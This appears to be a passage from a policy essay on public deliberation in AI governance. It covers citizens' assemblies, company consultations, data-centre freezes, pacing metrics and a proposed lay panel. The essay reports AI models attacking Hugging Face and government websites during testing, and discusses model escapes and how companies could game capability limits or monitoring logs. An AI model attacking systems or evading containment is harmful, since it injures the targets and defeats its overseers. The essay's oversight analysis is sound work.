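Anthropic trains its models partly by Constitutional AI, in which its staff write a list of principles, the "constitution". A second model picks which of two answers to a question fits a principle better, and training then steers the first model towards answers of that kind. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic acknowledged that this gives developers an "outsized role" in choosing a model's values, and described an experiment to see what would happen if the public wrote the principles.

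For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted nonsense. The participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements using Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, gibberish, and proposals it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275 statements.

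To choose among these, the researchers sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. If 90 per cent of one group and 85 per cent of the other agreed, the statement scored 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77. If 98 and 70 per cent agreed, it scored about 0.69. The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would go into the constitution and the second would not, although most people in both groups supported it. The researchers chose the cut-off to give the public's constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95.

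The multiplication stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, fairly, because a minority within either group could lose every vote. The method also avoids the hardest disagreements. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but both failed, so the public's constitution did not settle which should come first.

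About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on balanced information and on the needs of people with disabilities. The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, and compared them:

- Their abilities were practically the same. The public's model scored 72.3 per cent on a test of general knowledge and the other model 72.4, and on school mathematics they scored 85.6 and 85.2.
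- The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small".
- The public's model matched the opinions of Americans of every political leaning slightly less well, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.
- People who tried both models found them about equally helpful. The evidence on harmlessness is less clear, because Anthropic reported no significant difference in 2023 but the 2024 paper reports one that was barely significant.

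The experiment shows that a company can train a model on the public's principles without making it less capable. But the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution, so they could not establish that the public's model does what the public wanted.

It was also closer to consultation than to lay deliberation. Participants read and voted on one another's statements, but they had no witnesses to question and did not discuss the statements together.

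Anthropic made little use of the result. The two models were for research, and Claude's constitution was still the one that employees had put together. In 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who helps to design citizens' assemblies, criticized the process in an August 2026 essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She objected that a small internal team had again written the constitution, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts, though Anthropic's own experiment had, she argued, already shown that the public could take part. In 2025 the company had also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week, mainly about how they used AI and what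 they hoped to use it for.

Anthropic has a partial defence. The 2023 method produced a list of separate principles and left the model to resolve conflicts between them, which Huang and colleagues count among its limitations. Votes on single sentences cannot give a company an explanation of how a model should weigh honesty against kindness, for example. But the company could give a draft explanation to a citizens' jury and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting the jury's changes.

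In 2023 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered grants for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave, on policy questions from a list it supplied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received $100,000 each. One team had Americans develop guidelines on subjects such as vaccine information, and each guideline won more than 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. Several teams found that opinions could change from one day to the next. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, which is a good reason to invite people by post, as citizens' assemblies often do.

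OpenAI promised to set up a team to build the public's views into its models. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the rules. The respondents largely agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some rules where they did not. This is the clearest case of a company changing its rules in response to the public, but it was a survey, and OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks the programme's results fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have achieved.

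Meta's Community Forums involved the most discussion. In 2022 the company, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Participants met online in small groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual-reality service. Forums in 2023 and 2024 dealt with generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data. Each had more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Landemore considers the forums proof that public deliberation can work on a large scale, but she does not name a product decision that they changed. She wants Meta to turn them into a permanent institution.

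In all these cases, only the sponsor could act on the advice, and it had no obligation to. The jurors who debated embryo editing in Britain were in the same position, except that their sponsor could not change the law, while these companies can change their own models whenever they like.

### How a government should use AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held the first civic assembly on AI in the United States. In 2025 two local broadcasters reported that city officials in Washington state had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council responded by asking residents how the county government should use AI.

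The non-profit Civic Genius ran Snohomish County's civic assembly on AI. Its director told Mehr Demokratie, a German campaign for direct democracy, that it had mailed 15,000 invitations and hand-delivered about 250 more to reach people without a permanent address (*Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). Members received $500 each and free childcare. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work in early May 2026, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29 members. Eleven may have dropped out over the three weekends.

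A recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass. The assembly approved 35 of more than 50, including these:

- Humans should always make the final decisions.
- Staff should disclose when they have used AI to answer a resident's email.
- Residents should have legal recourse if someone leaks their data.
- The county should set up an oversight board of independent technical experts, residents and county employees.

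Another proposal, that AI should help employees but not replace a whole department or type of job, received 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, it failed by one vote.

The council kept the final decision. It had agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the proposals, much as the Irish parliament did with its assembly on abortion. The Herald, in *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, expected councillors to explain which proposals they would and would not adopt. In *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, Councillor Jared Mead told Sanford (2026) that the council probably could not adopt all of them but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July, and the council formally recognised their work, according to *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026). It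 is unclear how many of the recommendations have become county law.

The assembly's speakers included academics, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway, but no county employees. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. This was a weakness in the design, because members could not question the people whose work they were writing rules for.

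The question was also narrow. Hillary Moralez, a member, had arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and concluded that this was not an option. Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators steered the group back whenever someone raised the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some negotiation the organisers put them in an appendix. The organisers sensibly wanted members to concentrate on what the county directly controls, but that includes where developers may build data centres. The county council used that power before the assembly had presented its report.

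Belgium held a national citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty people drawn by lot met over three weekends and wrote down what they wanted from AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023. The panel could still advise governments on how to apply the law, but it was too late to affect what the law covered.

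The United Nations has no equivalent. In July 2026 it held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where governments and other groups discussed AI rules. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain and Ugandan Women in AI, wants to add community assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation to that process. The campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meeting, submitted recommendations for the next one, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

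Even if the campaign succeeds, the citizens would advise a forum that cannot itself restrict AI. The planned global assembly on genome editing, which seems never to have met, is a discouraging precedent. The AI campaign may have a better chance because it starts with local meetings, which cost less and do not need the UN's permission. Those meetings could at least show which questions people would put to a global panel.

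### Whether to build stronger systems

One company exercise might have affected which models reach the public. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a pilot in June 2023 in which the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to rank the risks of AI. The organisers said the ranking would inform model tests and release criteria. Strict criteria can hold back a finished model, so the ranking would have given lay people some influence over stronger systems. But OpenAI would still have written the criteria, and there is no sign that the ranking ever delayed a release.

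Local governments have more direct power because a data centre needs land and usually a permit. Several councils used that power in the summer of 2026:

| Place | Adopted | What the council froze | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 9 June | Applications for new data centres above 20 megavolt-amperes | One year, with a possible six-month extension |
| Snohomish County, outside its cities | 24 June | Applications to build or expand data centres of 2 megawatts or more | Six months, renewable |
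| Hillsboro, Oregon | 27 July | New land-use applications for data centres | 120 days |

Seattle's city council passed an emergency moratorium on data centers after developers proposed five large projects in the city. Its limit is roughly the electricity demand of 16,000 homes. The council cited "immense public outcry" over the possible effects on the environment, infrastructure and the economy (Seattle City Council, *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, as was Hillsboro's vote for a data center moratorium. Hillsboro was the first Oregon city to take this step, Bartholomew reported in *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (2026).

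At least one Seattle councillor's concerns went beyond local nuisances. Debora Juarez called the freeze "Seattle's position on AI and data centers" and said she would halt development of both if she could. The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion article, criticises the measure as symbolic politics with real costs.

These decisions involved little lay deliberation. The councillors were lay people with legal power, as in Cambridge in 1976 and Alameda in 2024, but all three freezes came quickly, and Snohomish County's came before any public hearing. The Snohomish County Council explained in *Emergency Ordinance No. 26-026* that developers could otherwise have filed applications under the old rules while it wrote new ones. State law required a hearing within 60 days, and the council must hold another before each renewal. Freezing first makes sense if the council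 uses the time to listen, and the Cambridge council appointed its review board only after securing a pause. But the Snohomish assembly, a group of residents who had already spent weekends studying AI, had little chance to discuss data centres.

The freezes stopped applications but let existing data centres keep operating. The readiness test requires that developers were about to apply. That seems likely for at least some of the five Seattle projects, but a developer still negotiating for land or electricity might lose no time. Hillsboro's freeze would have run out in late November unless the council extended it, and Snohomish County's will end on 24 December unless the council renews it.

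Nobody seems to have tracked whether the blocked projects moved elsewhere. Snohomish County acted 15 days after Seattle, and its council noted that proposals in the region had exposed the county's lack of rules. The council may have feared that developers Seattle had turned away would come to the county next, much as the biotechnology dispute spread from Cambridge to Somerville. The county's limit is about a tenth of Seattle's, so a data centre just under Seattle's limit would still be too large for the county.

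Companies will find it harder to move data centre projects elsewhere if more places refuse them. More than 70 American cities and counties, including Denver, Minneapolis and New Orleans, had temporary or permanent bans on data centres by June 2026, according to a news report that Currier quotes on his blog. The figure comes from a hedge fund's database. New York's legislature had also passed a temporary ban on building large data centres, but the governor had not yet signed it. A statewide ban would close off many sites at once. But the United States has more than 3,000 counties, and many want the tax revenue, so a company with enough money can probably still find a site.

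The effect on AI research is even less certain. The Seattle and Snohomish rules define data centres by their electricity use and data processing, so they cover ordinary cloud storage as well as AI. A company can also train a model in one state and serve customers in another, so a council that refuses a building may delay some computing capacity without delaying any particular model. Evidence that a freeze had slowed work on stronger systems would be a company postponing or shrinking a training run because it had lost a site, and no such case seems to be public.

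## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Research that was ready to run stopped only when someone withheld something the researchers needed. At present, no one is both able and willing to do this for frontier AI. Governments could withhold chips or require a licence, but the US government relies on companies' promises, and no lay body has power over the companies. The companies also have no agreed measure of danger that would trigger a review, and they do much of the work in secret. If every leading company paused for as long as Cambridge did, that would set the best models back by roughly 8 points on a widely used index. If only one company paused, the effect would be much smaller.

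### What could anyone withhold?

A halt to frontier AI research would immediately interrupt work already under way, whereas the Cambridge moratorium mostly covered laboratories that were not ready to begin. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on charts that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased internal models dated August, September and November. The November model scored markedly higher than Anthropic's best public one.

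Local councils can refuse data centres, as several did in 2026, but a company can train the same model somewhere else. Restricting advanced chips gives governments more control, because every leading company needs them and few firms can make them. The US government already restricts their export to China. Export controls let officials limit foreign competitors, but they don't restrain American companies.

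No American regulator licenses the training of AI models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Harvard and MIT also made a voluntary promise in 1976, but to a council that could pass a law if they refused. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, so the companies have little reason to fear that it will seek a law.

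Public opinion might change this. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now, and the Public Isn’t in the Room* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. These are opinions people already held, not judgements reached after deliberation, but legislators pay attention to them.

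The EU has more legal authority, since its AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model's access to the European market. But a gate at the point of sale would miss some of the worst recent failures. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that in the summer of 2026, AI models attacked the company Hugging Face and government websites in Australia and the United States while their developers were still testing them and had not released them to anyone. A lay gate would therefore have to apply inside the companies, before release.

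Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed laws that would reach that far. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. If Congress passed something like this, there would at last be a gate to which a lay process could be attached. None of the five elements gives the public a role, although Amodei had written in September that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave time for public deliberation.

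Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race. The biologist Jonathan King raised the same objection to the NIH guidelines in 1976. The objection is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, though it doesn't prove that Amodei's are bad.

### What would trigger a review?

The Cambridge council could use the NIH's containment levels instead of defining danger itself. The levels rested partly on guesswork, but biologists and the city could both look up an experiment's level before it started.

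The amount of computation used to train a model is one candidate for an AI equivalent. It is easy to state in advance, but it has become a poor guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心 reported. A rule requiring panel review only for training runs above that size would have exempted most of that year's Claude models. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

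OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call pretraining loss because they measure it after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, arguing that companies should use this measure to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

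In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). A company could presumably build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and it would predict ordinary text badly despite being capable. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other proposals.

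*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models whose results show the importance of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Those scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If so, the 22-point difference equals about nineteen months of progress at the average recent rate. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4o's level would have let o3 through.

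A trigger could be something the company does rather than a measure of danger. One example is letting a new model work unsupervised on the company's own research systems. Lay people can understand an event like that, and a company would find it harder to disguise than a test score.

### Can lay people see the work, and can it move?

The Cambridge board could ask the universities for reports and laboratory plans. An AI panel would start with much less information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world can't see what goes on inside AI companies. Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

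In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every use of their computers, so that they can publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, the share is 66 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. Lay people could use figures like these, since a juror can understand the difference without reading any code. But the juror must also trust the log, and Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with further checks.

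There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Details of a dangerous capability could help criminals, and Pachocki hesitated to publish OpenAI's loss figures because they show competitors where the company stands. A panel would probably have to rely on evaluators who see everything and summarise it, so choosing the evaluators would matter almost as much as choosing the panel members.

Frontier AI is harder to relocate than Florida's mosquito trial, which needed only another island, but easier than Harvard's balloon experiment, which only a few operators could launch. The largest companies depend on huge data centres, but they can spread them over several states and countries. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a paper on bringing public control to AI, lists "jurisdictional arbitrage", where companies choose the place with the weakest rules, among the main obstacles. Smaller training runs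 make this easier because they need fewer chips. A law that covers a company wherever it trains would be harder to evade than one that covers a single data centre, but it still would not apply to foreign companies.

### What would a seven-month pause be worth?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since 2024. The Cambridge moratorium lasted seven months, so a pause of the same length would hold the frontier back by about 8 points (14 × 7/12). That is a little over a third of the gap between the scores of GPT-4o and o3.

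Progress seems to have sped up since then. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. If the rate has doubled to 28 points a year, seven months would bring about 16 points of progress, and a pause of three and a half months would be enough to hold back the original 8.

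The result also depends on who pauses. The leads in the last two rows of the table are invented, and the calculation assumes that companies outside the pause keep improving at the usual rate.

| Who pauses for seven months | Points per year | Frontier held back by | Position of those who paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every leading company | 14 | 8 points | Unchanged relative to one another |
| Every leading company | 28 | 16 points | Unchanged relative to one another |
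| Only the leader, 3 points ahead | 14 | 3 points | 5 points behind the best rival |
| Only American companies, 7 points ahead of China's | 14 | 7 points | 1 point behind China's |

If only the leader pauses, the frontier stands still only until the next company catches up, which takes about two and a half months here. A lone pause therefore cannot hold the frontier back by more than the leader's head start. Faster progress makes the last row worse for the United States. At 28 points a year, the same pause would leave American companies about 9 points behind.

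These figures probably overstate the lasting delay. According to Lorica, Kaplan worries that companies would use a pause on pretraining to find better ways to train. If they recovered half the lost ground soon after resuming, an 8-point delay would shrink to 4 points. The index also measures ability rather than danger, so nobody can convert 8 points into a reduction in risk.

How people use the time matters more than the points. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to make models safer. Seven months is about 30% to 60% of the extra time he wants. But he rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable.

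### A citizens' assembly as a witness

The table shows why no company wants to go first. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that a global citizens' assembly could help. They describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials cite the race with China as the main reason not to slow the race between companies.

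Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a problem game theorists take from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at their post, but if any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if they doubt the others will stay. In the races, the stag represents slowing down together, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

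A hypothetical example shows how much trust matters. Suppose a company assigns a value of 10 to a shared slowdown, 4 to racing, and 0 to slowing down while a rival races. It should slow down if it thinks the chance that all its rivals will too is above 40 per cent. The accord had six signatories, so each company has five rivals. If it thinks each rival is 80 per cent likely to slow down, and their choices are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, so it should race. At 90 per cent each, the chance is about 59 per cent, so it should slow down.

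A small gain in trust can therefore change the outcome, and Landemore and Tang propose two ways to produce it. First, evaluators inside the companies would verify that each company was keeping its promise. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to believe the reports. The essay also calls for a witness that all sides find credible, and proposes an assembly that represents the world's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

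The argument fails if the game is not a stag hunt. Suppose racing while everyone else slows down were worth 12 instead of 4. A company would then do better by racing even if it were certain the others would slow down, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A witness could report that a company was racing but would not reduce its incentive to race. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he sees the race this way. However, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's proposal. They may well prefer a mutual slowdown, though agreeing with an essay requires no sacrifice.

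A global assembly would also need a way to get its decisions acted on, since no panel in the comparison stopped research by its moral standing alone. The Saami Council came closest, but its letter worked because the Swedish Space Corporation, which controlled the launch site, took notice. A global assembly would need similar backing from a government, a chip supplier or a major investor. Someone would also have to convene it, and the planners of the genome editing assembly apparently never managed to convene theirs.

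In her August essay, Landemore proposed a partial answer, a global constitution for AI with about the legal force of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke. Those who refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips. Those penalties would hurt, but only governments and companies could impose them, so the assembly would again depend on the parties it was meant to watch. She also expects a declaration to gain weight over decades, but the companies are improving their models every few months.

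The August plan also has a problem with independence. Within months, AI models would begin interviewing very large numbers of people on the companies' own platforms. Participants would then hold an online discussion, followed by national assemblies feeding into a global one. Landemore acknowledges that the models have skewed values and that a few companies would control them. A consultation hosted by OpenAI and Google could help with a first draft, but it could not easily convince the Chinese government that the two companies are trustworthy.

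An older proposal fits the historical record better. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas suggested that a citizens' assembly should join or replace OpenAI's appointed board, according to Democracy Without Borders, a campaign for global democracy. A board can tell a company to stop, so the assembly would control something the researchers need. But its control would cover only one company, and the third row of the table shows how little that might slow frontier AI development.

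### What should an assembly decide?

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates jobs that proposals for AI assemblies tend to mix together. An assembly is well suited to judging beforehand how much risk a society should bear and for what purposes. After something has gone wrong, it can judge whether institutions acted within the norms it set. It is badly suited to working out why a model misbehaved, because this requires speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details widely could be dangerous. In an emergency, officials should act within limits the assembly has already approved.

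Much of this division fits the earlier cases. The Cambridge board chose precautions without trying to estimate the chance that a bacterium would escape. After the attack on Hugging Face, a lay panel could likewise have left the diagnosis to engineers. It could have asked who wrote the rules for the test, as the councillor David Clem did about the NIH guidelines. It could also have asked when the company noticed the breach and how quickly it told the victims.

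Reviewing conduct afterwards has less support, since none of the sixteen cases included a lay panel with that job. It also comes too late if the harm is irreversible, as many people fear with AI. If a panel instead sets an acceptable risk in advance, such as a one in a million chance of catastrophe per year, somebody must still estimate the risk for a particular model. If experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, whoever picks the expert decides whether the model passes. Panels would do better to set conditions that an inspector can check.

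Tang has also argued against treating all AI alike. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang's view that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power should move to them from the least understood work. A panel that takes this approach can approve some work while holding back the rest, which is more useful than deciding only whether to stop AI.

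### Objections from speed, China and antitrust law

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. Lay deliberation can fit into a shorter process. Cambridge's council went from its first hearing to a finished law in under eight months, with a citizens' board in between. That is fast for legislation but still slow compared with AI progress. The remedies are to freeze the work first, as Cambridge did, or to set the conditions before anyone needs them.

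Competition with China is the most serious objection. In the last row of the table, American companies lose a six-month lead by pausing for seven months, and a panel that sits only in America cannot prevent this. In his September plan, Amodei left coordination with China until last and conceded that verifying compliance would be hard. Governments have made a start. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July, though its title describes the two countries moving further apart. A global assembly would need Chinese members who could speak freely and whom Beijing would also believe, and it is not obvious that both are possible.

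The objection applies less strongly to conditions than to a pause. If a panel required better containment for tests, and this delayed each model by three weeks, American companies would lose about 0.8 points at the September rate. The incidents of summer 2026 also harmed organisations in America and Australia, so the United States had its own reasons to prevent them.

Antitrust law makes voluntary slowdowns risky for companies. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already written that some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an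 antitrust exemption a ruse and argues that safety talks can go ahead without one.

The suit strengthens the case for a gate with legal force. A company that obeys a public rule is not making an agreement with its competitors, and its customers can't easily call the rule a cartel. But if companies set up a lay panel together and all promised to follow its advice on how fast to proceed, a plaintiff could argue that they used the panel to coordinate. A joint pause at a council's request, like the one Harvard and MIT accepted in 1976, would need careful legal advice today.

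### A standing panel, and where it would fail

A modest design would limit a lay panel to setting the conditions a company must meet before it lets a new model work unsupervised on the company's research systems or the live internet. These conditions would apply before release, so they would cover tests like those of summer 2026. They would also apply before a model can do much to build its successor.

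Congress would first have to give a regulator the power to forbid that step. Thirty people chosen by lottery would serve for a year, meeting twice, for three weekends each time, to hear from company staff, evaluators and critics of the industry. The critics would choose a third of the witnesses. The panel's conditions might require, for example, that a company test a model's hacking skills only on isolated machines, that it report any escape within three days, and that an outside evaluator be able to halt a test. The regulator would have a month to adopt each condition or publish its reasons for refusing.

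The panel would not vote on individual models. Evaluators paid by the regulator would check each model against the conditions. At its next meeting, the panel would review how the companies and the regulator had behaved. If Congress let the panel lapse, the last set of conditions would stay in force. That rule would avoid both the accidental ban that followed the end of the US Ethics Advisory Board and the accidental freedom that followed Cambridge's mistake with its bylaws.

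The Trump administration would probably be the first obstacle to this design, because it prefers an accord to a regulator. If Congress did act, the definitions would be the next weak point. Companies update their models continually and could increase a model's independence so gradually that no single step counted as the start of unsupervised work. British embryo law has a similar gap, since embryo models grown from stem cells need no licence.

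The conditions would also become outdated quickly. In the six months between meetings, the frontier would gain about 7 points at the September rate, or 14 if the rate has doubled. A rule about isolated machines might stay sensible, but one that named a particular test could be useless by the next meeting. The regulator could adjust the details between meetings, but that would move the real decisions back to specialists.

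Even a panel that worked as intended might change little, and it probably wouldn't stop the AI race. Lay panels have nearly always let research continue, and members of an AI panel would hear from people who hope AI will cure diseases, as the genome editing juries heard from patients. They would most likely pick precautions that evaluators had already recommended, much as the Cambridge board did. The panel would still be worth having if it made those precautions compulsory for companies that would otherwise skip them.

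One company could try a version of this without waiting for Congress. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators on its own initiative, and it could invite a lay panel to set conditions for them to check. It could also draw on existing assemblies to form the panel. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), from a meeting on citizens and AI, includes the idea of a funded body that commissions deliberations from such assemblies. A voluntary panel would be advisory, and if the company rejected a condition, the members could do little more than publish the refusal.
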